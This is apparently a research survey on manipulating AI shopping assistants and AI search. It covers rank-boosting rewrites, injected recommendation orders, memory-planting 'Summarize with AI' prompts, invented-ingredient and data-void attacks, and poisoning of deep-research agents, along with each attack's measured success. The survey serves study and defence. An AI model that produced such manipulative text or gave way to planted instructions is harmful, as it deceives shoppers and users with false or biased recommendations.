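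The search improved results for 63 of the 75 combinations of instruction and ranking model, but much of the improvement only undid the damage from a poor start. On GPT-5, which the search had not used, eleven of the fifteen final instructions still slightly worsened the target's average rank, and the best one gained 0.11 places. Averaged over all five ranking models, the best final instruction gained about 0.3 places, while a one-sentence request to GPT-5 to improve the description gained 0.56. The optimised instructions were given to GPT-4.1, an older model, so a seller might gain more from a better rewriting model than from a better instruction.

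Smirnov (2026), in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, trained a model to rewrite search extracts so that an AI overview would be more likely to cite them. In his simplified overview, a model receives seven to ten search results, each with an address, a title and a short extract, and picks three to cite. The rewriter, a small version of Google's open model Gemma, produces several versions of one extract. Reinforcement learning rewards the versions that the overview cites and adjusts the rewriter's parameters to make similar rewrites more likely.

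Training failed when the rewriter could read only its own extract, and succeeded once it could also read the competing ones. Smirnov concludes that a text's appeal depends on the texts it competes with. He also had to reward the rewriter for keeping the extract short, because otherwise it learned to win by writing more than its competitors. With these changes, training worked against gpt-4.1-nano, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-5-nano. It failed against gpt-5-mini, whose choices depended heavily on the web addresses, which the rewriter could not change. Smirnov suggests that this caused the failure, but he does not rule out limits in his training method. His test set had only 90 requests.

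### When is rewriting legitimate marketing?

The ranking objectives have no term for truth, so the search scores a true sentence and a false one equally if they raise the rank equally. Whether the text is honest therefore depends on the limits the seller adds.

Bagga and colleagues added such a limit. Their fifteen starting instructions had little in common, but the optimised versions were similar: keep the facts, make the text easy to scan, and use words that buyers are likely to search for. Three volunteers compared 100 rewrites from one of these instructions with the original listings and rated their faithfulness at 91.1 out of 100 on average. Such rewriting is hard to distinguish from good copy-editing, and it could satisfy Martinez's proposed conditions for legitimate optimisation.

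Smirnov's rewriter had looser limits. His prompt told it to "take the best" from competitors' extracts. When it rewrote Walmart's extract for gift cards, it added details about redemption and in-store pick-up from other shops' extracts. Smirnov then planted in a rival's extract the absurd claim that buyers could use its watch straps to rope people. The rewriter copied the claim into its own text, and the overview cited that text. A shop using such a tool could unintentionally publish false statements about its own products.

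Other methods produce deceptive text more directly. CORE's review variant invents a customer, so the review is fake even if its claims about the product are true. In one of Xing and colleagues' examples, the program falsely described a novel as a Pulitzer Prize winner. Its objective rewarded only a better rank and natural wording, and the false claim achieved both. Kumar and Lakkaraju's strings contain no false claims, but they give the shopper no useful information, and they led Llama-2 to recommend a $199 machine to someone who wanted a cheap one.

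Bagga and colleagues argue that ranking models that flag suspicious listings can push sellers towards honest copy. They started the search with dishonest instructions and set it to find versions that would rank well without being flagged. At first, an instruction to use extreme superlatives lowered a listing by 4.14 places on GPT-5, and all the ranking models flagged every listing it produced. After six rounds of revision, the listing gained 0.52 places, and the models flagged fewer than 8% of the rewrites. The revised instructions specified a neutral, trustworthy tone and no exaggeration.

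This result is good evidence that blatant advertising can backfire, but weaker evidence that honesty helps, because a model might accept an invented test result in sober prose as readily as a real one. In the SIREN trial, the tour operator rose when its false claims became more specific and less like advertising.

### Does text found on one model work on another?

A seller often won't know which model a shop uses, and may be unable to test thousands of versions of a text on it. Optimised text is therefore more useful to an attacker if it also works on models other than the one it was optimised on.

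Xing and colleagues' readable texts transferred well between small open models. Texts for cameras gave an average rank of 3.37 on Llama-3.1-8B, the model used for the search, and between 3.32 and 3.92 on three others. On GPT-5.1 the average was 5.76, no better than the 5.5 expected without an attack, so Xing and colleagues don't claim that their method works reliably on commercial models.

CORE's strings also came from Llama-3.1-8B but did better, putting the target first in 33% to 37% of trials on the four commercial models in the same five categories. This could be because those models are older than GPT-5.1, or because the substitute had examples of their rankings to imitate.

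How well a text transfers can also depend on which model it was found on. Caville and colleagues replayed SIREN's winning texts on both Claude models, with the same pages in the same order. For a request about vegan pizza, texts found on Haiku put the target first in every replay on Haiku but in only 17.5% on Sonnet. Texts found on Sonnet put it first in 83.3% of replays on Sonnet and in all of them on Haiku. For the wildlife tours, texts found on Haiku succeeded in only 22% of replays on Sonnet. The researchers could not test the opposite direction there because the pages exceeded Haiku's input limit, so the evidence for strong transfer from Sonnet to Haiku comes from six texts for one request.

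The stopping rule may explain part of this asymmetry. SIREN stops as soon as the target comes first, and in the trials that covered every technique, it succeeded sooner and more often on Haiku. A search on Haiku may therefore end with a cruder text that would fail on Sonnet, while a search on Sonnet continues until it finds a stronger one. If so, text that an attacker tunes on a resistant model would also tend to work on less resistant ones.

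| Method | What the attacker needs | Readability | Transfer to other models | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju | Model parameters | Gibberish | Limited gains on commercial models, in tests by Jin and colleagues | Llama-2 |
| *StealthRank* | Model parameters | Partly fluent | No useful effect on GPT-5.1, in tests by Xing and colleagues | Four small open models, in the same tests |
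| Xing and colleagues | Model parameters | Mostly fluent | Good between small open models, no useful effect on GPT-5.1 | Four small open models, GPT-5.1 |
| Pfrommer and colleagues | Answers | Readable prompts | Worked on Perplexity | Several models, Perplexity |
| Caville and colleagues (SIREN) | Answers | Mostly readable, some encoded | Strong from Sonnet to Haiku, weak in reverse | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 |
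| Jin and colleagues (CORE, query-based) | Answers | Fluent | Better than earlier methods, by their account | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4, Grok-3 |
| Bagga and colleagues (E-GEO) | Answers | Ordinary sales copy | Close to zero gain on GPT-5 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick |
| Smirnov | Answers and rivals' extracts | Ordinary sales copy | Training failed against gpt-5-mini | Small GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models |

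An attacker needs more than access to a model. SIREN and CORE tune each text to a particular request and set of competitors, which a seller on the open web would have to guess. Caville and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether a text keeps working when the other pages change. Bagga and colleagues' rewriting model wasn't given the request, and its gains were far smaller than the jumps from last place to first in CORE. It was also required to keep to the facts, so it's unclear from their test which of the two restrictions reduced its gains more.

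## Once a model has read the text, what decides whether it gives way?

The texts that SIREN found on Claude Haiku often failed on Claude Sonnet, so the wording alone doesn't determine whether a model gives way. Other researchers have varied the model, the position of the text, the format of the comparison, and the information the model had beforehand.

### Pairs, sets and lists

The broadest of these tests used rankers that pick the passage that best answers a search query. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended a 2025 experiment by Qian and colleagues with two kinds of injected instruction. One changes the task by ordering the model to name the attacker's passage as the most relevant. The other changes the criteria by redefining relevance so that the attacker's passage qualifies.

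A ranker may compare two passages at a time, choose the best of a small set, or put a whole list in order. Yin and colleagues used sets and lists of four. They first ran each comparison without an attack, then added the instruction to a passage the model had not chosen. They counted a success if the model now put that passage first. The table shows success rates on one collection of queries, with the instruction at the end of the passage.

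| Model | Two passages, new task | Two passages, new criteria | Best of four, new task | Best of four, new criteria | List of four, new criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 71.0% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
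| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 99.98% | 99.8% |

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini gave way almost every time in all these formats. For the smaller models, the result depended on the combination of format and instruction. Instructions that set new criteria changed 8% of Qwen3-8B's choices between two passages but 84% of its choices among four, while instructions that set a new task worked somewhat better with two passages than with four.

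In these figures, attacks don't get consistently harder or easier as the number of options grows. However, the figures cover only two and four options, and the model's task also differs between the formats. In the MPMA experiments, praise worked just as well against more competitors, but that test covered one model and one kind of tool. This evidence is too limited to predict how an attack would fare in a list of fifty products.

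### Size, architecture and position

Larger models were generally easier to redirect. Attack success rates rose fairly steadily with size in Google's Gemma 3 family and less regularly in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The smallest Qwen3 model followed an attacker's new task in 99.9% of its choices between two passages, more often than any larger Qwen3 model, but when the attack gave it new criteria instead, it ranked the attacker's passage first in only 2% of its lists. Larger models may be easier to redirect because a model that follows its developer's instructions well also follows an attacker's well. The attacks seldom worked on Gemma-3-1B, but even without an attack that model ranked passages worse than an ordinary keyword search, so its resistance has no practical value.

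Flan-T5, an older family of Google models, was a more useful exception. The attacks succeeded in only about 3% of its choices from pairs and sets, and its ranking quality did not suffer. Flan-T5 has an encoder that reads the whole input in both directions before a separate decoder writes the answer, whereas most current models process text from left to right. Yin and colleagues suggest that this design makes an instruction at the end of a passage less influential. But they tested only two sizes of one family, and its training differs from that of newer models, so the architecture may not be the cause. Flan-T5 also failed to produce valid lists, with or without an attack.

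Yin and colleagues then measured the effect on a whole page of results by adding instructions to every irrelevant passage among the hundred that a keyword search had retrieved. They scored how well the ranker's top ten matched human judgements, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.66 to 0.29, below the 0.51 that the keyword search scored alone. The researchers acknowledge that no ordinary seller could edit all those pages.

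In that test, instructions at the end of a passage did more harm than instructions at the start for 14 of the 15 models. Position mattered much less when a model compared two passages, with one large exception. New criteria changed 95% of Qwen3-32B's choices when they came at the end of a passage and 58% when they came at the start. Attacks tended to work better in collections of short passages, perhaps because the instruction made up more of the text.

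### When an order backfires

Yin and colleagues did not test any Claude models. Paeng (2026) tested them in *The Injection Paradox* and found that an explicit instruction could make a model recommend the target less often.

Paeng collected 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds, most of them blog posts, gave them to a model and asked it for the two best products. The target was the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, a little-known product with competitive specifications. Four of the documents were about it, and Paeng altered one, a blog review. In one version, Paeng inserted an order to recommend the product, repeated in three places, which made the review about 10% longer. Another version had only persuasive text: an emotional personal story, signs that the information was up to date, and a self-declared expert who ranked the product first. A combined version had the order, the persuasive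 text and a sensational opening, which made the review three times as long.

The table shows how often each model put the target in its top two, in 100 runs for GPT-4o-mini and Haiku and 50 for the others.

| Model | No attack | Persuasion only | Order only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
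| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The fall on Opus is far too large to be chance. The fall on Sonnet, from 13 runs to 4, could more easily be chance because Paeng made so many comparisons. Three GPT-5 models moved in the same direction as GPT-4o-mini, although Paeng reports the order's effect on them only in a lengthened review. In that test, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 24% to 82%.

The Claude models never refused to answer. They filled the two places with other brands, mostly Apple, Samsung and Sony, so a shopper would have no reason to suspect anything.

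A model that ignored the altered review would still have three good documents about the target. To see what it would do with only those, Paeng replaced the review with one of an unrelated product. Opus then recommended the target in 28% of runs, compared with 8% with the order and 0% with the combined text, so the altered review was worse for Edifier than no review. On Sonnet, the same replacement gave 8%, the same as inserting the order. Sonnet may therefore have just ignored the altered page, and the evidence that the penalty extended to the brand's other pages comes from Opus.

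Paeng repeated the combined attack on two famous brands, Apple and Samsung. Opus recommended Apple's earbuds in 42% of runs, down from 76%. Its rate for Samsung's earbuds fell from 34% to 20%, but that drop could be chance. Sonnet showed no clear change for either brand, and Haiku recommended both more often. When the altered page was about Apple's earbuds, Edifier's rate barely changed, so the models were not disregarding the documents in general.

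Paeng proposes that safety training leads the model to treat the order as a violation and to trust the whole brand less. The experiments don't establish this, because Haiku also has safety training but showed no such effect, and Paeng acknowledges that a simpler association with the words in the brand's name would produce the same results.

### Warnings did not restore the brand

Paeng tried several additions to the developer's instructions to see whether Opus and Sonnet would then treat the product fairly. A general warning about advertising and manipulation raised Opus's rate from 8% to only 12%, and a specific warning about injected orders raised it to 20%. Neither helped Sonnet. The most effective addition told the model to judge by noise cancellation, battery, audio codec, water resistance and price, and contained no warning. It raised the rate to 36% on Opus and 22% on Sonnet. Paeng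 reports no run with this instruction on the original documents, so the criteria may have favoured the product regardless of the attack.

In another test, Paeng had both models record whether each document contained an injection before they ranked anything. The models found the injected instruction in every run, and in 96% of runs they wrote that they would ignore it and judge the product on its merits. Even so, Opus recommended the product in only 4% of runs, and Sonnet never did. When Opus reasoned step by step about the original documents, under a somewhat different prompt, it recommended the product in 72% of runs.

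### What this means for an attacker, and for a rival

An attacker who doesn't know which model will read the page takes a large risk by ordering the model to choose a product. The same order can make one model choose the product more than twice as often and another almost never choose it. Persuasive text was safer because it raised the target product's rate on all seven models that Paeng tested, and on five the rise was clearly more than chance. This agrees with the SIREN results on Claude models.

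A company could also use the penalty against a competitor by publishing a blog post about the competitor's product with a clumsy order to recommend it, so that the model treats the order as the competitor's attempt to cheat. The competitor might never find the cause, because its own pages would be unchanged.

Paeng suggests this could happen but did not test it on a live system. Paeng altered a genuine review, whereas a rival would add a new one, so part of the 46-point fall on Opus may come from losing a good review. The rival's post would also have no effect unless the model retrieved it. If the shopper's assistant used a GPT model rather than Opus, the post might promote the competitor the rival meant to harm.

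### Unfamiliar names and invented dangers

Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, describe another way to make a model rate rival products lower, without giving it an instruction. A seller truthfully states that its product does not contain a certain ingredient. The ingredient doesn't exist, so the model searches for it and finds pages the seller has planted, which link it to serious illness. The model then gives a lower rating to every product without the same assurance.

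Davidson and colleagues tested this with lists of seven beauty products, food supplements, jobs or rental homes. In the most realistic version, the false health information appeared after the list, as a simulated search result. Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved the seller's item up in most categories. GPT 5.4, the Grok models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly ranked it no higher than they did without the attack, and sometimes lower. When the same information came from the user, before the list, nearly every model moved the item up. The researchers attribute the difference to training that makes models give less weight to tool results than to what the user writes.

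A model's resistance in one test therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance in another. GPT-5.4 followed a planted order in Paeng's experiment but mostly ignored the invented danger, while the larger Claude models did roughly the reverse. How the documents reached the model may explain part of this, since Paeng put them directly into the model's context instead of returning them through a search tool.

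The method relies on the model knowing nothing about the ingredient. If the ingredient is real, the model already has information about it that can contradict the planted pages. But a model that distrusted all unfamiliar names would also reject new things that are real. Davidson and colleagues asked eight models to judge from names alone whether things were real, and scored how well each separated real names from invented ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The models scored at least 0.98 on names from before 2023 but only 0.56 to 0.71 on names from February 2026 or later.

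A model's knowledge of a brand might protect that brand in a similar way. GPT-4o-mini and Haiku never recommended the Edifier earbuds without documents, so their chances depended entirely on the documents. On Opus, the earbuds lost more than the famous brands did. This comparison is weak because the brands also differed in number of documents and starting rate.

Recognising a deception doesn't always stop it from working. In one example from Davidson and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 called the health information fabricated but still moved the item up. *Sell Me This Stock* reports that a check on an investment adviser flagged altered data in almost every turn, but the adviser's recommendations became no more suitable.

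### How much is a persuasive sentence worth?

Praise can settle a choice between nearly identical tools, but a model might drop the praised option as soon as it has a real disadvantage. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) tested this in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed models pairs of headphones or coffee machines with matching ratings and specifications, added one sentence praising one product, and raised that product's price in steps. They also balanced the order of the two products.

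S(g) is the share of runs in which the model picks the product with the sentence when that product costs a fraction g more. The sentence's price-equivalent is the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½.

At equal prices, six kinds of sentence each won at least 95% of the choices. Their price-equivalents, however, ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. For $100 headphones, a price difference of about $1.60 cancelled the advantage of the weakest kind, and a difference of about $21.40 cancelled that of the strongest. A success rate near 100% between equal products, such as the one in the MPMA tests, can therefore reflect only a slight preference.

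The tested sentences included sales claims, such as the number of customers who had bought the product. The effects varied by model, and several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are old. Price is only one kind of disadvantage, and a model may treat a higher price as a sign of quality.

### Choosing what the model reads

A website that selects posts for a model can influence it without writing anything. *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (first published in May 2026) tested this with 2,785 decisions by four open models. Before each decision, the model scrolled through ten screens of posts, and the experiment varied which posts it saw and in what order. In the clearest cases, a one-sided feed raised the share of runs with a given decision from 5% to 100%. The paper also claimed that feeds could sway an undecided model but could not change a choice it already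 favoured.

An October revision withdrew part of this. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) acknowledges that the original feeds came from separately written sets of posts, which differed in relevance and rhetoric as well as in the side they took. The large shifts could therefore have come from better writing on one side. Usman also found that the evidence did not support the general claim about undecided models.

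The revision used one pool of 100 synthetic posts about remote work, balanced for how strong the opinions were and how heated the language was. When Llama 3.2-3B read a balanced selection, it recommended a mainly remote company in all 50 runs. When it read mostly pro-office posts, it recommended a mix of office and remote work in 34 of 50 runs. Changing only the order of the same posts had no clear effect. Gemma 4 recommended the mix in all 300 runs, regardless of which posts it read.

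In further tests on seven open models, the effect varied with the question as well as the model. One model, Apertus, shifted toward the feed's position on office policy but away from it on how to judge employees' performance. A warning that an untrusted system had picked the documents made almost no difference on average.

Usman also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With 45 one-sided documents, none of the 18 combinations of model and question showed an effect that stayed significant after correction for the number of tests. The models may still be susceptible, because each combination had only 20 pairs of runs and some answers shifted after just five documents. The software around the model may also account for some of the resistance.

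Usman points out that following the evidence in a feed isn't in itself a mistake. The danger arises when a model treats a biased selection as representative. To exploit that, an attacker needs control over what the model reads, which a seller with one product page doesn't have.

| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Orders helped the target on GPT models and hurt it on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Invented dangers worked on Claude models but mostly not on GPT 5.4. | Strong that families differ, weak on why |
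| Model size | Larger open rankers were usually easier to redirect, but orders backfired on the larger Claude models. | Moderate, with clear exceptions |
| Architecture | Flan-T5 resisted nearly all orders. | Good for Flan-T5, weak for the architecture as the cause |
| Place in the document | The end usually worked better than the start. | Moderate, mostly from open models choosing the best of four |
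| Source of the text | Text from a search tool had less effect than text from the user. | Moderate, from Davidson and colleagues alone |
| Number of options | No consistent direction between two and four. | Weak |
| Pairs, sets or lists | Large differences on small models, little on the most vulnerable ones. | Moderate |
| Prior knowledge | Familiarity seems to limit both false claims and damage to a brand. | Weak for brands, moderate for invented ingredients |
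| Command or persuasion | Persuasion raised the target's rate on all seven models in Paeng's test, while orders ranged from large gains to large losses. | Moderate, from one product in one language |
| A real disadvantage | Most persuasive sentences lost their advantage before the price difference reached 26%. | Moderate, partly from older models |
| Selection of posts | One-sided selections moved several open models. Order alone did not, and GPT-5.6 showed no clear effect from long feeds. | Moderate, from synthetic posts on one subject |

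## Is this happening in live products and on the open web?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers put the adversarial text straight into the model's input or pointed the search engine at it. A seller on the open web has to get the text to the model without that help. To know whether preference manipulation happens in practice, we need evidence that companies attempt it, that their text reaches the model, and that the model's answer then changes. The evidence for attempts is strong, but whether the text reaches the model and changes its answer depends heavily on the subject and on the website that carries the text.

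### Orders planted in an assistant's memory

The best evidence of attempts comes from a 10 February security post by Microsoft (2026). Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 different prompts that tried to plant a promotional message in an assistant's memory, the notes that many assistants keep about a user between conversations. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

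Such a prompt typically sits behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opens the reader's own assistant with a message already filled in. The message asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores that instruction, it may treat it as the reader's own preference in later conversations. One financial blog used this method to present itself as the place to go for cryptocurrency and finance. The most aggressive messages contained whole passages of marketing copy.

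These injected instructions don't need to appear in search results, because one click puts them in the user's own message. That may make them more effective, since Davidson and colleagues found that models gave more weight to what the user wrote than to what a search tool returned.

The companies were clearly targeting AI, since the messages tell the assistant what to remember. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that their makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Every case involved a real business, not a criminal group. However, Microsoft did not measure whether assistants stored the messages or whether their later recommendations changed. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier attacks no longer worked on Copilot, its own assistant. Its example of a finance chief who clicks such a button and later commits millions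 to a supplier is hypothetical. The count of companies is a minimum, because it covers only links in the emails that Microsoft could see.

Companies can also pay other firms to do this work. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies 13 firms that advertised GEO services between January 2025 and March 2026. In the English-speaking market, entry prices ran from $29 to $2,500 a month. Some of the services are ordinary marketing, such as tracking how often a chatbot names the client, but several firms also offer to place posts on forums and media sites.

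### Old search spam rarely gets through

Website owners have tried to deceive search engines for decades. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same tricks work on AI search. They searched Google for 11,800 terms and looked for spam sites among the top 50 results. They kept 1,000 pairs, each made up of a search term and a spam site, with 200 pairs for each of five techniques, including keyword stuffing, cloaking and link farms (networks of sites that link to one another). They then entered the terms into four commercial AI search products and five open-source ones, three times each.

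Chen and colleagues divide the work of an AI search engine into three stages: *understanding* (which includes deciding whether to search), *retrieval*, and *summarising* (which includes choosing the sources to cite). On average, 15.7% of the attempts ended in the understanding stage because the system did not search. Retrieval excluded 98.2% of the attempts that reached it, and summarising excluded 85.2% of the remainder. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 843 reach retrieval, 15 reach summarising, and 2 end up among the cited sources, which gives the headline figure of 99.78% blocked. ChatGPT cited none of the spam sites. Komo, a small commercial product, was the weakest; based on its figures, about 16 in 1,000 attempts got through.

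Some of this protection was accidental. ChatGPT ran no search for 75.8% of the terms, in most cases because it had treated the bare search term as a statement. A shopper who asks which camera to buy would not have that protection. The test also favours the AI products because Chen and colleagues selected sites that had already succeeded on Google for one exact term. When they entered the AI systems' rewritten queries into Google, 98.16% of those queries no longer brought up the spam site. Rewording the query was therefore enough to defeat most of the attacks, whether or not the AI systems recognise spam better than Google does.

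The 99.78% figure is good evidence that spam tuned to Google rarely carries over to AI search, but weak evidence about how pages written for AI search would perform. The models were also old, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5.

### Pages written for AI search

Chen and colleagues tested such pages too. They set up 450 blogs on their own domain, each promoting a different brand of the same type of product. Seven groups of 50 blogs each used one technique aimed at language models, an eighth group used an old spam technique, and the ninth had plain text. They asked each AI product for recommendations ten times and told it to search only that domain.

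The two most effective techniques overall were filling the page with queries that an AI system was likely to produce when it rewrote the user's question, and halving the average paragraph length. Among the test pages that Perplexity retrieved, 7.3% were plain, 19.8% had the added queries and 28.1% had the short paragraphs. The claim that the two techniques doubled the manipulation rate rests on comparisons like this.

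The percentages are shares of the researchers' own successes, so nine equally good groups would have 11.1% each. A technique can therefore double its share even if the system almost never recommends any of the pages. In Perplexity's final answers, every share was a multiple of 12.5%, which suggests that there were only about eight successes. The ranking also changed between products. On Perplexica, an open-source system, pages with added queries did much worse than plain ones.

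The blogs competed only with each other, so the experiment can't show whether either technique would lift an unknown brand above established shops. It also has no results for ChatGPT or Gemini, whose models would not open the test sites. Shortening paragraphs is ordinary editing that an honest site owner might do for human readers.

### Posting where the assistants already look

In a more realistic test, Liu and colleagues published ordinary posts without directing the AI products to them. In March 2026 they recorded which websites ten AI search products cited in answer to 120 questions. For each product, 20 websites supplied between 20.5% and 70.8% of the citations. Many of these sites accept posts from the public. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 such platforms, and met only low or medium barriers on 15.

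In April they published 27 articles, covering three topics on nine of these platforms. The topics were an invented concept, an opinion on an already widely discussed subject, and an invented product. Each article contained markers, which were distinctive phrases or numbers that let the researchers recognise their own text in an answer. They then asked all ten products the same questions every day for a week.

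| Topic | Products that cited an article within seven days | Later answers that cited an article | Later answers that contained a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The last two columns count only answers from systems that had cited an article on the topic, starting from the day each system first did so. Over all 1,004 answers in the week, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker. The markers are better evidence that the text changed the answer, because a system can cite a page without using anything distinctive from it. For the invented product, 31 of 85 later answers cited an article but only 4 contained a marker. Neither measure shows whether the system recommended the product.

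The weak result for the product does not extend to all commercial subjects. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including products, food and places, and published three posts on each. Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation or marker, and 28.8% of all 2,100 answers contained a marker. The original product questions ended by asking whether to buy, which may have increased competition from real products, but the researchers could not separate this effect from other differences between the topics.

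The choice of platform made a large difference. In five further comparisons, the researchers put one article on a platform that AI products often cited and a matching article on a platform that the products rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited platform appeared first every time. The best of the other platforms needed 20 posts before any product picked one up. A WordPress blog that the researchers hosted themselves had no citations after a week, even with 40 posts. A little-known seller's own website may therefore be one of the worst places for its adversarial text.

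The researchers also paid a GEO vendor $14 to publish posts about an invented imaging technique. The vendor published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms 28 minutes after confirming payment. Within the next hour, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its markers, which had not appeared in any product's answers before the purchase.

In this one case, somebody sold a service aimed at AI answers, the text reached a live product, and the answer changed. But the customers were the researchers themselves, and they had chosen a subject nobody else had published anything about. The purchase shows that the service exists and can work, but it doesn't show how many merchants use it or how often it works for them.

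Removing the text doesn't undo its effect immediately. After Liu and colleagues deleted their 27 articles, Doubao kept citing deleted material about the invented concept for the remaining four days of the test.

### Why subjects with few sources are easier

The BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed that one blog post can change what chatbots tell people. In an article that the Namibian Sun reprinted, he describes how he ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked about the subject, though they sometimes noted that it might be a joke. Claude did not repeat it. Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he was following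 up a tip that people were doing this all over the internet, and that his own site gets little traffic.

Researchers call a subject with few or no reliable pages a *data void*. The ranking of journalists by hot dogs was one, because nobody else had published such a ranking. When somebody asks about a subject like this, the planted page may be the only close match, so the search engine retrieves it. The model has learned little or nothing about the subject in training, and no other retrieved page contradicts the claim. On a traditional results page, a reader could see how little material there was, but a fluent answer hides that.

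Later coverage of the hoax partly filled this void. When Gizmodo asked ChatGPT about the subject afterwards, ChatGPT linked to articles about the experiment and attributed the story to a single misleading or humorous source.

An attacker can also create a data void by inventing a name, as Davidson and colleagues did with a nonexistent ingredient. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested this approach on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. They made up 56 claims, including that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red, and published one web page for each. Twenty-five days later, they asked each model about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, collecting 504 answers.

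The planted page contributed to the answer or appeared among its sources in 31% of cases. The choice of website mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. Pages on a domain more than six years old succeeded in 78% of answers from Gemini, 52% from Sonar Pro and 38% from ChatGPT. Pages on new sites that the researchers did not submit to Google never succeeded. If Germain's site was already well established, this may explain why his post worked within a day while the WordPress blog failed after 40 posts.

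These figures count a planted page as a success even when the model cites it only to question it. Of the 149 answers that used or cited a planted page, 40 contained a warning or expressed doubt. The other 109, about 22% of all the answers, passed on the content without either. Sceptical questions made a warning more likely but did not reliably keep planted pages out of the answers.

Guerra and colleagues also tested whether a page's writing mattered by adding statistics, inline citations, an early summary and similar features to 46 of the 56 pages. These features had been associated with more retrieval or citation in their preliminary test. Here they had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds of success. Wording had much larger effects in the experiments where a page competed with others that the model had already received. A planted page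 in a data void competes with few others, so the main difficulty is getting the search engine to find it.

The method works for a seller only if people ask about the invented name. Guerra and colleagues give the example of a made-up supplement called Ulvexa. A parent who has heard of it on a forum may ask whether it is safe and get the seller's own text as the answer, but one who asks which supplements are safe will get an answer drawn from a much larger set of pages. A new cryptocurrency or fund could also have few independent pages about it, so a promoter who gets people to look it up by name would have a similar advantage.

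Fewer sources may make an attack easier. This explanation is plausible and fits both sets of results, but nobody has yet shown it in a controlled experiment or measured the size of the effect. Guerra and colleagues tested only data voids, and the three topics that Liu and colleagues compared differed in other ways.

Subjects that many web pages already cover may also be vulnerable if an attacker edits a page that AI systems already retrieve. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a long report with citations. For common subjects, including investment advice, these agents kept returning to the same pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. An attacker who added as few as 13 words to one such page could get agents to retrieve the planted text in 57% to 76% of runs and cite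 it in 38% to 51% of reports.

According to SEO-Day's *13 words can manipulate deep-research AI agents* (2026), one added sentence got an invented cryptocurrency called BananaCoin into a report as a long-term investment option. SEO-Day also explains that the researchers inserted the text into search results inside a simulation, using three open-source systems, and did not edit any live page. On the live Reddit or Wikipedia sites, moderators might remove the text before an agent read it, and the experiment can't show how often that would happen.

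### Risky shops in chatbots' answers

*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, November 2026) describes a test by a company called Podqi. Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands, and about matters such as the brands' regional websites. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Some of these sites impersonated real or defunct retailers, and others sold counterfeit goods.

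Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment, and only 9% warned the shopper away. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that included a risky site. Landymore also mentions that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found ChatGPT recommending cloned shops that steal bank details.

These results show that live chatbots recommend bad sites, which puts shoppers at risk, but they don't show that anybody wrote the sites to influence a language model. If a criminal copies a retailer's website to fool shoppers and ordinary search engines, the copy could end up in a chatbot's answer even if the criminal never thought about AI. Landymore reports no hidden commands or other text aimed at models, and gives no figure for how often an ordinary search engine shows the same sites.

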